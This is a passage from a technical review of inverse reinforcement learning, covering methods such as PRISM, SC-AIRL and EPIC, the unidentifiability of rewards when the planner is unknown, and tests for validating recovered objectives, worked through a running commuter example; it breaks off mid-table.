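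Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated task designed to require memory of the past, in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares. Each time the agent met a barrier, its hidden frustration counter rose by one, and the probability of giving up and turning back rose by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM predicted withheld traces best, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. It also had the smallest error in the recovered values for turning back, at 5.60 against 6.12 for the Markov-chain method and 6.74 for a single reward. For crossing the grid, the appendix shows a lower error for a single reward than for PRISM, at 2.06 against 2.40, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM's was the lowest. Memory of the past therefore gave a modest advantage on this task.

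The mouse data came from ten thirsty animals that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where they could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 traces of 500 steps and fitted three intentions. The log likelihood on withheld traces was −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL 48%. One intention led towards the water and another towards the entrance. The third had no clear destination, and the researchers called it exploration.

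This comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage, because its network takes the current action as input before assigning the step to an intention. If the commuter tossed a fair coin at every park, nobody could predict her choices more than half the time. But a model with one intention for always going through the park and another for always going around it would appear to predict them perfectly if its network received each choice before assigning the intention. If Sheng and colleagues computed the withheld scores from the same network outputs, as their formulas suggest, this could account for some of PRISM's advantage. Giving the network only the previous actions would rule this out.

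To study human behaviour, the researchers used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people operated robot arms by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into segments that the researchers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries looked similar across objects and settings, although nobody had labelled the phases beforehand.

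These phases may not be separate objectives. A person who wants to put a cup on a shelf has to approach it, grasp it and carry it, and one fixed reward for having the cup on the shelf would produce all three in that order. The commuter likewise walks to the park gate and then through the park without changing her objective. A fixed reward fails to explain such behaviour only if the state leaves out something that matters, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. The hidden intention may then represent the missing information rather than a separate objective.

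Likewise, a mouse that has just drunk can't get more water for 90 seconds, so it has a good reason to leave even if its thirst hasn't changed. The state includes the mouse's location but not the time since it last drank. Adding that time and refitting a single reward would show how many of the switches remain. Any remaining switches could still have other causes, such as a change in how far ahead the animal plans.

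### The number of intentions and their names

Zhu et al., Shah et al. and Sheng et al. all set the number of intentions by hand. Zhu et al. defend this because it lets researchers choose how finely to divide behaviour, depending on what they want to study. Some earlier Bayesian methods infer the number from the data, but Zhu et al. note that these methods tend to create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. A later version that favours staying with the same intention reduces the switching but requires heavy computation.

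In Sheng and colleagues' results, the score on withheld data was still improving at six intentions, the most they tried, so predictive accuracy doesn't determine the number of intentions either.

| Number of intentions | Mice | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The researchers chose three intentions for the mice because the task had two obvious goals, water and home, which left one intention for everything else, and because SWIRL's main results also used three. For the robot arms, they stopped at four because the extra segments were very short and they could no longer name them. These choices are sensible for a readable description, but they are also part of the reason the method found intentions that could be named. If the researchers had followed the score alone,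 they would have reported at least six intentions, some of them without names.

PRISM returns numbered intentions, which the researchers name after the fit by inspecting each one. "Water" is easy to defend because the preferred moves lead to the water port. "Explore" is harder to defend because a leftover category for behaviour that the other two intentions can't explain would also have no clear target.

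The published maps for the mice show policies, although the paper calls them reward maps. They give the preferred move at each place and how strongly the mouse prefers it to the alternatives. The rewards behind them are more ambiguous, because PRISM fits a free parameter for each action in each state, with no features and no anchor action to rule out potential shaping. The maps are useful for showing where the mouse tends to go under each intention, and they are easy to check against the recordings, but they don't show how much the mouse values water compared with getting home.

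## Allowing for limited planning and mistaken beliefs

The commuter's weights of −0.5 per minute and +3 per unit of greenery assume that she looks all the way home before she sets off. Suppose instead that she weighs only the next leg of the walk. At A she then compares 4 minutes to the park gate with 10 minutes along the street, and ignores whatever lies beyond the gate. Writing m for the weight on a minute and g for the weight on greenery, her recorded choices now require

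at A: −6m = 1.13

at B: 2m + g = 2

The equation for B stays the same because both paths from B lead straight home. The solution is about −0.19 per minute and +2.38 per unit of greenery, which makes a unit of greenery worth 12.6 minutes instead of 6. To someone who considers only the next leg, the route by the gate looks six minutes shorter than the street. If she minded walking very much, she would head for the gate almost every evening. She does so on only 75.5% of evenings, so the analyst concludes that walking time hardly matters to her.

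Both sets of weights reproduce her choices exactly. They differ because the analyst assumed a different *planner* for each, the process by which a person turns a reward and beliefs into actions. Potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even when the analyst knows the planner, and not knowing the planner adds to the ambiguity.

### Planners that fit any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour does not rule out any reward if her planner is also unknown. For every reward and every pattern of behaviour, some planner turns the reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

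Their formal setting gives the person one definite action in each state, so take the commuter's favourite route, through the park. All of these combinations produce it:

| Planner | Reward | What she would want |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what she does |
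| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |
| Plans all the way home, but reverses the sign of every reward | +0.5 per minute, −3 per unit of greenery | Long walks without greenery |

Most people would reject all four as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to exclude absurd ones in statistics, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The first three combinations in the table need only a few more lines than that, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic account is longer because it must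 also separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Reversing every sign in a realistic account adds almost nothing to its length, so preferring simple explanations does not exclude the reversed version either.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account has the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

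More data would not help, because the analyst in the theorem can already predict every action. Observing more environments can help when the planner is known, but the reversed account makes the same predictions as the original in every environment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, compares this with science, where we can use either of two theories to make predictions if those predictions can never differ. Rewards are different because people also act on them. A navigation app that tried to satisfy the reversed reward would send the commuter on long detours away from the park.

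Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such an app could do. An app's *regret* is the value of the best policy minus the value of the app's policy, both measured by the person's true reward. If the app has no information about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward compatible with her behaviour. With two routes to choose from, an app that tossed a coin would have half the maximum regret on average, and one that always recommended the same route could have the maximum.

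### Grounds for choosing a planner

The theorem allows the analyst to make assumptions about how people plan, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that such an assumption is necessary. They call it *normative* because no observation of behaviour can establish it. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. For example, a neighbour who saw the commuter walk into the same dead end every evening would conclude that she was lost rather than that she liked dead ends.

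Psychology can make such assumptions more specific. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two 2015 papers in which Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments showing that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and tend to stop exploring a line of action once it involves a large loss. The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues is also consistent with limited planning, because a planner that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit.

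A more ambitious idea is to derive biases from the effort that thinking takes, so that an apparent mistake is actually the best use of a limited brain. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this could fully explain human planning. It seems extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people's goals are roughly those that evolution selected for, which they think is plainly false.

Another approach is to watch people pursue a reward that the researcher already knows. Suppose a researcher pays the commuter for every minute she saves in an unfamiliar maze. Her choices there would show whether she looks beyond the next turning, and the researcher could then apply the same planner to her walks home. The theorem still holds, but this method replaces an assumption about planning with two that are easier to examine. The first is that she wants little besides the money during the experiment,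 and the second is that she plans her walks home in the same way. The second may be wrong, because she may think harder when she is being paid.

Changing the environment can also show which planner a person uses, if the analyst is considering only a few. If the council locks the park, a commuter who plans all the way home will head for the gate on 26.9% of evenings. One who considers only the next leg will still do so on 75.5%, because that leg hasn't changed. Ten evenings of observation would typically favour the correct planner by more than 100 to 1. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, note that the closest attempt to learn a planner without first specifying its form also needed several environments. That attempt represented the planner as a neural network, so what it learned was hard to interpret.

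### When the assumed planner is wrong

A model that assumes the wrong planner may still fit the data well. Suppose the commuter considers only the next leg, with weights of −0.5 per minute and +3 per unit of greenery. She heads for the gate on 95.3% of evenings and goes through the park on 88.1% of her visits to the gate. The usual method, which assumes she plans all the way home, fits these figures perfectly with weights of +0.44 per minute and +1.13 per unit of greenery.

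| How she plans | Heads for the gate | Weights if the analyst assumes full planning | Weights if the analyst assumes next-leg planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the way home | 75.5% | −0.50 and +3.00 | −0.19 and +2.38 |
| Next leg only | 95.3% | +0.44 and +1.13 | −0.50 and +3.00 |

She chooses the gate because the first leg is short, but her journey ends up longer than it would have been by the street. The analyst, believing that she foresaw this, would conclude that she wanted the extra minutes and report that she enjoys walking.

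People also discount delayed rewards in ways that the standard planner cannot represent. With a fixed discount factor, the order of preference between two future rewards stays the same as they approach. That order can reverse under *hyperbolic* discounting, because value falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and more slowly afterwards. A common form divides a reward by 1 + D, where D is the number of steps until it arrives.

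Suppose the street home passes a bakery. Eating a pastry there is worth 5 to the commuter, and arriving home two steps later, hungry for a good dinner, is worth 8. Five steps before the bakery, the pastry is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the dinner is worth 8/8, or 1, so she intends to walk past. At the bakery door, the pastry is worth 5 and the dinner 8/3, or 2.67, so she buys the pastry.

If she knows this about herself, she may avoid the street. A standard planner never gains by removing an option, so an analyst who models her as one would have to conclude that she dislikes the street, even though she buys a pastry whenever she walks down it. The softmax rule does not solve the problem, because it treats errors as random and this one happens every time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues as showing that repeated errors of this kind mislead methods that assume random noise.

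Skalse and Abate analysed misspecified choice models in 2023 and extended the study of ambiguity to non-exponential discounting in 2025. In both cases, different combinations of reward and planner can produce the same behaviour.

### Beliefs the analyst does not share

A planner also needs beliefs about where each action leads. The commuter examples have assumed that her beliefs are correct. Suppose she has no interest in greenery but believes that the path through the park takes 4 minutes instead of 10. She values that path at 4 × (−0.5) = −2, the same as a well-informed commuter who likes greenery. Their other action values also match, so the two commuters make the same choices at A and B.

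Mistaken beliefs can also hide the effect of a changed environment. If she still heads for the gate on 75.5% of evenings after the council locks the park, she may not be planning far enough ahead, or she may not know about the lock.

Most methods leave no room for this, because they estimate the transition model from the recorded data and then assume that the person believes it. *Inverse rational control* instead assumes that she plans well given her own model of the world, and estimates that model along with her reward. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the same approach in large simulated environments. Their method looks for the reward and beliefs that maximise

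average log π(a | s) + λ × average log p̂(s′ | s, a)

where p̂ is the transition model the person believes in. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain her actions. The second measures how well her beliefs predict what actually happened. The analyst chooses λ, which states how accurate her beliefs are likely to be.

Without the second term, the method can explain an action by raising its reward or by making the person more optimistic about where it leads. Wei and colleagues say that it therefore cannot separate a high reward from false optimism. A large λ forces the commuter's beliefs close to the recorded walking times, so only a taste for greenery can explain her choices at B. Assuming that her beliefs are this accurate seems right for a path she takes on two evenings out of three, but it is a weaker assumption for a route she has tried once. A single λ cannot account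 for this difference.

Wei and colleagues found that a large λ also makes the learned policy more robust. Outside the recorded data, the estimated transitions tend to be pessimistic, so the policy avoids unfamiliar situations. Their algorithms outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots in MuJoCo. This result is evidence that joint estimation produces good policies from limited data, but the tests involved no people and did not check whether the method can recover someone's mistaken beliefs.

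To check the commuter's reason directly, the council could put up a sign at the gate with the correct walking times. She will still go through on 88.1% of her visits if she likes greenery, but that share will fall to 26.9% if she was wrong about the time. The researcher could also ask her how long each path takes, which is easier than asking how much she values greenery.

### Limits on attention and computation

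Even a person with accurate beliefs may not work out the best action every time. To allow for this, Jarrett and colleagues describe a person by a list of parameters, which can include her reward, discount factor and biases. The analyst chooses which parameters to fix in advance and estimates the rest from behaviour. Standard IRL is the special case in which the analyst fixes everything except the reward.

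Some parameters must be fixed, because otherwise Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies. But Jarrett and colleagues argue that perfect planning is a stronger assumption than necessary, and that it hides much of what a reader would like to know. A hospital might want to know how aggressively a doctor treats patients, or how flexible her decisions are, and a reward alone does not show either.

Their main example, *inverse bounded rational control*, has the person maximise

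expected reward − α × (decision cost) − β × (specification cost) − η × (recognition cost)

The decision cost measures how far her way of choosing actions departs from a default. The specification cost does the same for her model of how the world works, and the recognition cost for how she updates her beliefs after an observation. The multipliers weight these costs. This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter. The larger a doctor's α, the more she follows routine instead of adapting to each patient.

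If the default is to choose every action equally often, the decision cost alone gives the ordinary softmax rule. Other defaults can describe habit. Suppose the commuter's default is to go through the park on 80% of her visits to the gate, and α is 1. The log odds of going through are 2, of which habit supplies 1.39. With the weight on time held at −0.5, the weight on greenery falls from 3 to 1.6. The analyst cannot tell from her choices at B how much of the total comes from habit, and so has to fix either the habit or the weight. The parameters in such a model are easy to name, but each additional one adds another way to explain the same choice.

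### Doctors whose beliefs change with each test

In medical diagnosis, the doctor's beliefs change throughout the trace. Each test for Alzheimer's disease, for example, changes her estimate of how likely the patient is to have it. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2021) introduces INTERPOLE, a method that estimates how the doctor updates her beliefs and what she does at each level of belief.

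The update multiplies the doctor's previous belief in each condition by how likely she thinks the test result is under that condition. Suppose she believes there is a 30% chance that a patient is impaired, and thinks the test is positive for 90% of impaired patients and 10% of healthy ones. After a positive result, her belief rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the true rates are 70% and 30%, it should have risen only to 50%. INTERPOLE does not require the doctor's assumed rates to be correct.

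To connect beliefs with actions, the method gives each action a typical belief, μ. It then makes an action more probable the closer her present belief b is to that point:

π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²)

where η controls how sharply she switches between actions. (Again, this η is a separate quantity from the one above.) Suppose the typical belief for ordering a scan is an 80% chance of impairment, the typical belief for waiting is 20%, and η is 5. At 79% she orders the scan 97% of the time, and at 50% she is equally likely to do either. A reader can see that the boundary lies at 50%, and that an exaggerated trust in the test carried this patient across it.

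This model has no reward. Hüyük and colleagues consider a reward too indirect to explain individual actions, and for an audit of one doctor's decisions they may well be right. However, the model does not explain why the doctor's boundary is at 50%. She may think that a missed diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary scan, or she may simply follow local practice. If the scan became cheaper or more dangerous, the model would keep predicting the old boundary, as behaviour cloning would.

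Different combinations of beliefs and boundaries can also explain the same action. A doctor who ordered the scan after a positive result could have overestimated the test, or could have correctly judged the chance to be 50% and needed only 30% to act. INTERPOLE limits this problem by using the same rates to predict the recorded test results. This favours beliefs that match the records, much as Wei and colleagues' second term does. The estimates become more stable, but they tend to make a doctor who misjudges the test look better informed than she is.

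### People who are still learning

A person may also be wrong at first about the reward itself. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what an observer can infer while someone is still discovering what she likes, and finds that it depends on how she learns.

Suppose we know only that the commuter has *no regret*, meaning that her average shortfall compared with the best plan shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which action is best in a situation by assuming it is the one she last took there. If there is only one situation, the total loss from following this rule is at most her total shortfall plus 1. But no method can guarantee finding out how much better the best action is. If she eventually takes the park route every evening, we know that a unit of greenery is worth more than four minutes to her, but it could be worth five minutes or fifty.

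An observer can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes. The paper's other learner follows a softmax rule, and her estimates of the action values gradually approach the true ones. The observer counts how often she takes each action and converts the frequencies into values, as in Hotz and Miller's first step. Her early, uninformed choices matter less as the record grows.

Suppose the commuter takes the street for her first 20 evenings because she hasn't noticed the park, and then follows her usual pattern. Over the first 100 evenings, she heads for the gate 60.4% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.42 instead of 1.13. Over 1,000 evenings, the log odds are 1.05. If an analyst knew when she discovered the park, they could drop the first 20 evenings.

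These theorems hold only for learners who meet their assumptions. The observer needs to know how consistent the softmax learner is, and in tasks with several states the method recovers action values instead of rewards. The paper leaves open whether an observer can predict the softmax learner's whole policy with an error that grows slowly enough.

### A planning depth that changes with the situation

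Kim and colleagues tried to estimate a reward and a planner from the same human data. Their method, SC-AIRL (state-conditional adversarial IRL), assumes that a person has one reward but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. PRISM instead assumes that the planner stays the same and explains changes in behaviour by changes in the reward.

SC-AIRL starts from the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, in which a classifier learns to tell a person's steps from a policy's. It replaces the single policy with several, one for each *planning depth* h. Each policy learns from the shared reward added up over the next h steps, and a separate estimate, called a critic, stands for everything after that. Once the reward and the policies have settled, the researchers freeze them and train a *router*, a small neural network that gives each depth a probability in each state. The final prediction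 is a mixture:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s)

With the commuter's true weights, a next-leg planner heads for the gate on 95.3% of evenings and a full planner on 75.5%. A router that weighted the two planners equally at A would predict 85.4%. A full planner who valued greenery at 13 minutes would also head for the gate on 85.4% of evenings, so the mixture is informative only if the assumption of a single reward is right.

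"Depth" is also less literal here than in the commuter example. Kim and colleagues show that if every critic were perfect, all depths would give the same training signal on average, because the critic would correctly estimate the value of everything beyond the last step. The policies differ in practice because the critics learn from limited experience. A depth of 10 describes how the researchers trained a policy, so a person following that policy doesn't necessarily think ten steps ahead.

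### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

The researchers fitted separate models to each person in two computer tasks. In one, 52 people guided a figure across several roads within 30 seconds. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points for being hit by a car. At each step they could wait or move in one of four directions. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps.

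In the other, which used data from an earlier driving study, 47 people drove along a three-lane road with 35 other cars. Their score rose with the square of their speed, and 72.4% of the drives ended in a collision. Every 0.2 seconds they could carry on, speed up, slow down or change lanes. The planning depths were 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

Kim and colleagues withheld 8 of the 40 road layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. Averaged over repeated training runs, the results were:

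| Model | Crossing: actions predicted | Crossing: average log probability | Driving: actions predicted | Driving: average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | −0.95 | 79.4% | −0.62 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | −1.58 | 71.8% | −1.51 |
| Several depths, mixture fixed within each episode | 61.7% | −1.66 | 67.5% | −1.74 |
| One depth | 61.0% | −2.11 | 65.4% | −2.68 |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | −15.67 | 62.9% | −4.42 |

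SC-AIRL's predictions were more accurate than the standard adversarial method's by about ten percentage points in crossing and nine in driving, but behaviour cloning still predicted better in both tasks. In driving, people carried on in 79.4% of the withheld steps, so a rule that always predicted "carry on" would match behaviour cloning and beat SC-AIRL. Accuracy in the driving task is a poor measure of how well a model explains drivers' behaviour. Accuracy is more informative in crossing, where the most common action made up only about 41% of steps.

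Only part of the improvement comes from letting depth vary with the situation. Compared with a mixture fixed at the start of each episode, the router added 3.0 percentage points in crossing and 4.3 in driving. Its share of the improvement was even smaller when measured by log probability. In one driving run, log probability rose from −2.66 with a single depth to −1.59 with an equal mixture of all four depths, and to −1.50 with the router. Most of that gain came from averaging, which keeps a model from assigning almost no probability to an action just because one policy never takes it.

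The researchers also trained the router directly to predict people's actions, as in behaviour cloning, which gives it an advantage over standard adversarial IRL. To test whether depth is what matters, they could train four policies of the same depth from different random starts and combine them with the same kind of router.

SC-AIRL compared better with behaviour cloning when the models had to play the crossing game themselves. People reached the other side in 51.9% of the withheld episodes. SC-AIRL succeeded 7.8 percentage points more often than people did, standard adversarial IRL 27.0 points more often, and behaviour cloning 13.6 points less often. SC-AIRL also came closer than the standard method to waiting as often as people did. However, the adversarial models' training reward included a bonus or penalty from the game when an episode ended, so their behaviour does not come entirely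 from the inferred reward.

### How far the inferred rewards agree

Changing the planner could have changed the reward completely, as it did for the commuter. To check whether it had, Kim and colleagues calculated the correlation, for each person, between the rewards that the two methods assigned to the same actions in the same states.

| Average correlation between rewards | Crossing | Driving |
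|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Two runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of standard adversarial IRL | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The methods agree with each other almost as well as each agrees with itself. The reward therefore depends less on the planner here than the commuter example might suggest, perhaps because both methods use critics that account for the distant future. The rewards could still be wrong, since both methods rely on the same type of classifier and could make the same errors. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have found each person's true reward, and they advise against applying the inferred rewards in a different environment.

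The inferred rewards at least reflect more than what people usually do. The researchers divided the crossing states into ten groups by position and distance from cars. The inferred reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten groups, but people waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. This is consistent with people wanting to cross but waiting because of what would happen if they moved forward.

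SC-AIRL's reward is still a neural network without named features or trade-off rates, so the planning depth is meant to be the interpretable part of the model.

### Anxiety, impulsivity and planning depth

To see whether the inferred depths reflect differences between people, Kim and colleagues compared them with questionnaire scores. They calculated how much each person's depth varied with the situation and how much it shifted near a vehicle. They expected the variation to be related to anxiety and the shift to *motor impulsivity*, the tendency to act without thinking.

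| Depth measure and trait | Task | Correlation | After controlling for game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in depth, anxiety | Crossing | −0.30 (p = 0.033) | −0.23 (p = 0.108) |
| Shift near vehicles, motor impulsivity | Crossing | −0.18 (p = 0.214) | −0.25 (p = 0.080) |
| Shift near vehicles, motor impulsivity | Driving | +0.29 (p = 0.048) | +0.42 (p = 0.003) |

More anxious people varied their depth less, but the relationship weakened and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for game score. In simulations, Kim and colleagues found that differences in people's overall mixture of depths could also produce this relationship, so it may have nothing to do with adapting to situations. The result also depends on how long the router trains. In one training run, the correlation was almost zero when training stopped early and −0.30 after 10,000 steps.

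The correlations with impulsivity have opposite signs in the two tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that people generally shifted towards shallower policies near cars when crossing, and towards deeper ones when driving. So in both tasks, more impulsive people shifted in the same direction as everyone else, but further. This explanation is consistent with the data, but most readers would not expect it from the idea that "impulsive people plan less far ahead", and the crossing result is too weak to support it much.

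The driving result is the strongest statistically, but it relies on a measure that is hard to reproduce. When the researchers retrained the model on the same people, the depth shifts from different runs correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28. They averaged three runs to reduce this noise, but with correlations that low, roughly half of the remaining variation between people would still come from chance differences in training.

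The depth may also reflect something simpler, such as caution. In the driving task, the deeper policies braked more, accelerated less and crashed less often. Kim and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each person braked, accelerated and changed lanes near other cars. The correlation with impulsivity was then +0.27 (p = 0.082), or +0.40 (p = 0.010) if they also controlled for game score. These actions do not explain the whole relationship, although the evidence for the remaining correlation depends on controlling for the score.

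Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing this interpretation by putting the same people under time pressure. If the router measures how far ahead people look, time pressure should shift it towards shallower policies without changing the inferred reward.

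## Testing a recovered objective

Like an inferred planning depth, an inferred reward needs tests that it could fail, and each kind of test exposes different errors.

| Test | What a failure exposes | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate people with a known reward and try to recover it | A method that cannot find the reward | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
| Predict withheld actions | Overfitting, or a poor choice model | Which of the rewards that fit is the true one |
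| Predict behaviour after the transitions change | A reward that only describes past habits | Rewards that agree about this particular change |
| Refit with new starting values, samples or sessions | Results that depend on chance | Errors that recur in every fit |
| Compare with instructions, questionnaires or other measurements | A reward unrelated to other evidence about the person | Other explanations for the agreement |
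| Change one component experimentally | A wrong weight, or a weight on the wrong component | The weights on everything else |
| Ask readers to use the reward | A reward that people cannot understand | Whether the reward is true |

### Simulated people with known rewards

In a simulate-and-recover check, the analyst chooses a reward, simulates someone who follows it, and fits the simulated record as if it came from a real person. For example, we could simulate 1,000 records of 100 evenings each, using the commuter's weights of −0.5 per minute and +3 per unit of greenery. The estimates should centre on those values, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain them. A failure would point to a programming error, too little data or a reward that cannot be identified from behaviour.

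This test is easier to pass if the simulated person plans exactly as the method assumes. We can make it harder by simulating a commuter who discounts what lies beyond the park gate, then fitting her walks with a method that assumes a discount factor of 1.

| True discount factor | Estimated weight per minute | Estimated weight per unit of greenery | Minutes per unit of greenery |
|---|---|---|---|
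| 1 | −0.50 | +3.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.41 | +2.81 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.31 | +2.63 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | +2.06 | 65 |
| 0 | +0.44 | +1.13 | – |

The true trade-off rate is six minutes in every row, and every row fits the simulated choices perfectly. Here, a small error about the planner distorts the recovered rate to a limited extent, but a large one makes it meaningless. Publishing a table like this lets readers judge how much the result depends on the assumed planner.

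People may also plan differently from the model in ways other than discounting. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) consider people who attend to only part of a scene, and show that inferences that account for this differ systematically from those of standard IRL. For example, a driver who cuts in front of a van may like taking risks or may not have noticed the van.

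Simulating people who lack the effect of interest is also useful. To check their measure of how much planning depth varies with the situation, Kim and colleagues simulated people whose mixture of depths was the same in every situation. The true variation was zero, but refitting the model gave a median of 0.25. People whose depth did vary gave 0.43, so much of an estimate of that size could be an artefact. The check held the policies fixed, so it didn't test whether the method recovers the reward.

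### Predicting withheld actions

Analysts usually fit a model to part of a record and test it on the rest. If they withhold only individual steps, the model can do well without having learnt anything general, because neighbouring steps of a walk are nearly duplicates. Withholding whole walks tests whether the model can predict the same people on another occasion, and withholding every walk by some people tests whether it can predict someone new.

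A large drop in accuracy on withheld data suggests overfitting. In one run of Kim and colleagues' road-crossing task, behaviour cloning predicted 76.5% of actions on the road layouts used for training and 68.8% on new ones. The accuracy of standard adversarial IRL dropped less, from 57.0% to 54.4%, but was lower on both sets of layouts.

But high accuracy on withheld data does not show that the recovered reward is the true one. The shaped and log-policy rewards would predict the commuter's withheld evenings as well as the true reward does, no matter how many evenings the analyst withheld. Banerjee and colleagues note that imitation works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. Predicting behavior outside those conditions requires stronger assumptions, such as that a reward drives the behavior, so an inferred reward should outperform imitation there.

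### Predicting behaviour after a change

A changed environment is a stronger test if the competing rewards predict different behaviour in it. The commuter's move to the flat beside the gate would help to choose among the rewards that fit her walks, but locking the park would not. After the move, the original reward predicts that she takes the short way home on 95.3% of evenings, the reward with zero anchors predicts 26.9%, and the shaped reward predicts 99.8%. If the original reward is right, about four evenings would typically favour it by 100 to 1 over the reward with zero anchors, while reaching the same odds against the shaped reward would take about 48.

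The analyst should write down the predictions before seeing the new behaviour, and should include a model without a reward for comparison. Rawat and Rust point out that a model without a reward can also predict the effects of some new policies if past policies varied enough. They compare forecasts from inferred preferences to computer-simulated crash tests, because the forecasts are faster and cheaper than trying a policy out. The forecast for Danish car taxes is an example, but it doesn't test the inferred preferences until somebody compares it with what car owners do under a new tax.

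### Fitting the model again

Refitting the same data from new starting values shows whether the recovered objective depends on those values. Refitting to new samples of evenings or people drawn from the record shows how much it depends on which ones happened to be included. A second session weeks later also shows whether the person has changed. Comparisons between sessions should use trade-off rates, since raw weights also reflect how attentive the person was.

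Kim and colleagues fitted standard adversarial IRL twice to the same people's driving. The two rewards agreed well on average, but for one driver their correlation was only 0.42, so an interpretation of that driver's reward would mostly describe chance features of one training run.

Even these correlations are hard to interpret, because two different rewards can imply the same choices. In the crossing task, the shaping term accounted for a median of 41% of the variance in the classifier's score. For one person, the correlation between the full score and its reward term was only 0.34. A useful comparison must therefore remove differences in shaping and scale.

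### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Suppose that on Saturdays the commuter spends each hour at home, in the park or walking between them, and her reward depends on where she begins and ends the hour. The table gives her reward and two others that an analyst might recover.

| Hour | Her reward | Doubled and shaped | Likes staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Home to park | −1 | +1 | −1 |
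| Park to home | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Park to park | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Doubling the commuter's reward and shaping it with a potential of 3 for the park gives a reward that expresses the same preferences. The other reward describes someone who prefers to stay wherever she is. With two or more hours to spend, the commuter does best by leaving home for the park, whereas this person does best by staying at home. Plain correlation with the commuter's reward is misleading here because it is higher for the reward that doesn't match her preferences (0.82) than for the one that does (0.76).

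*EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), solves this in two steps. The first removes shaping. For each move, we add the average reward of all moves that begin where it ends, and subtract the average reward of all moves that begin where it begins. (The full formula also discounts future rewards and subtracts a constant, neither of which matters here.)

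In the commuter's reward, moves that begin at home average −0.5 and moves that begin in the park average +0.5. "Home to park" therefore becomes −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and "park to home" becomes −1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2. The four values for each reward are now:

- her reward: 0, 0, −2, 2
- doubled and shaped: 0, 0, −4, 4
- likes staying put: 2, −1, −1, 2

The second step removes scale by calculating the correlation ρ between two of these lists and converting it to a distance:

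distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This distance runs from 0 for a perfect correlation to 1 for exactly opposite rewards. The doubled and shaped reward is at distance 0 from the commuter's, and the reward for staying put is at 0.38. Two rewards at distance 0 can have different values, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, but they differ only in ways that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

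EPIC averages over combinations of place, action and destination without checking whether they can occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC may therefore evaluate a learned reward far from its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is *sound*. A sound measure guarantees that if the distance between two rewards is small, a policy chosen for one will not do badly under the other.

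The commuter's choice at A, outside the station, can show how EPIC fails. Suppose that after its first step, two rewards have these values and are zero everywhere else:

| Action and destination | Possible? | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
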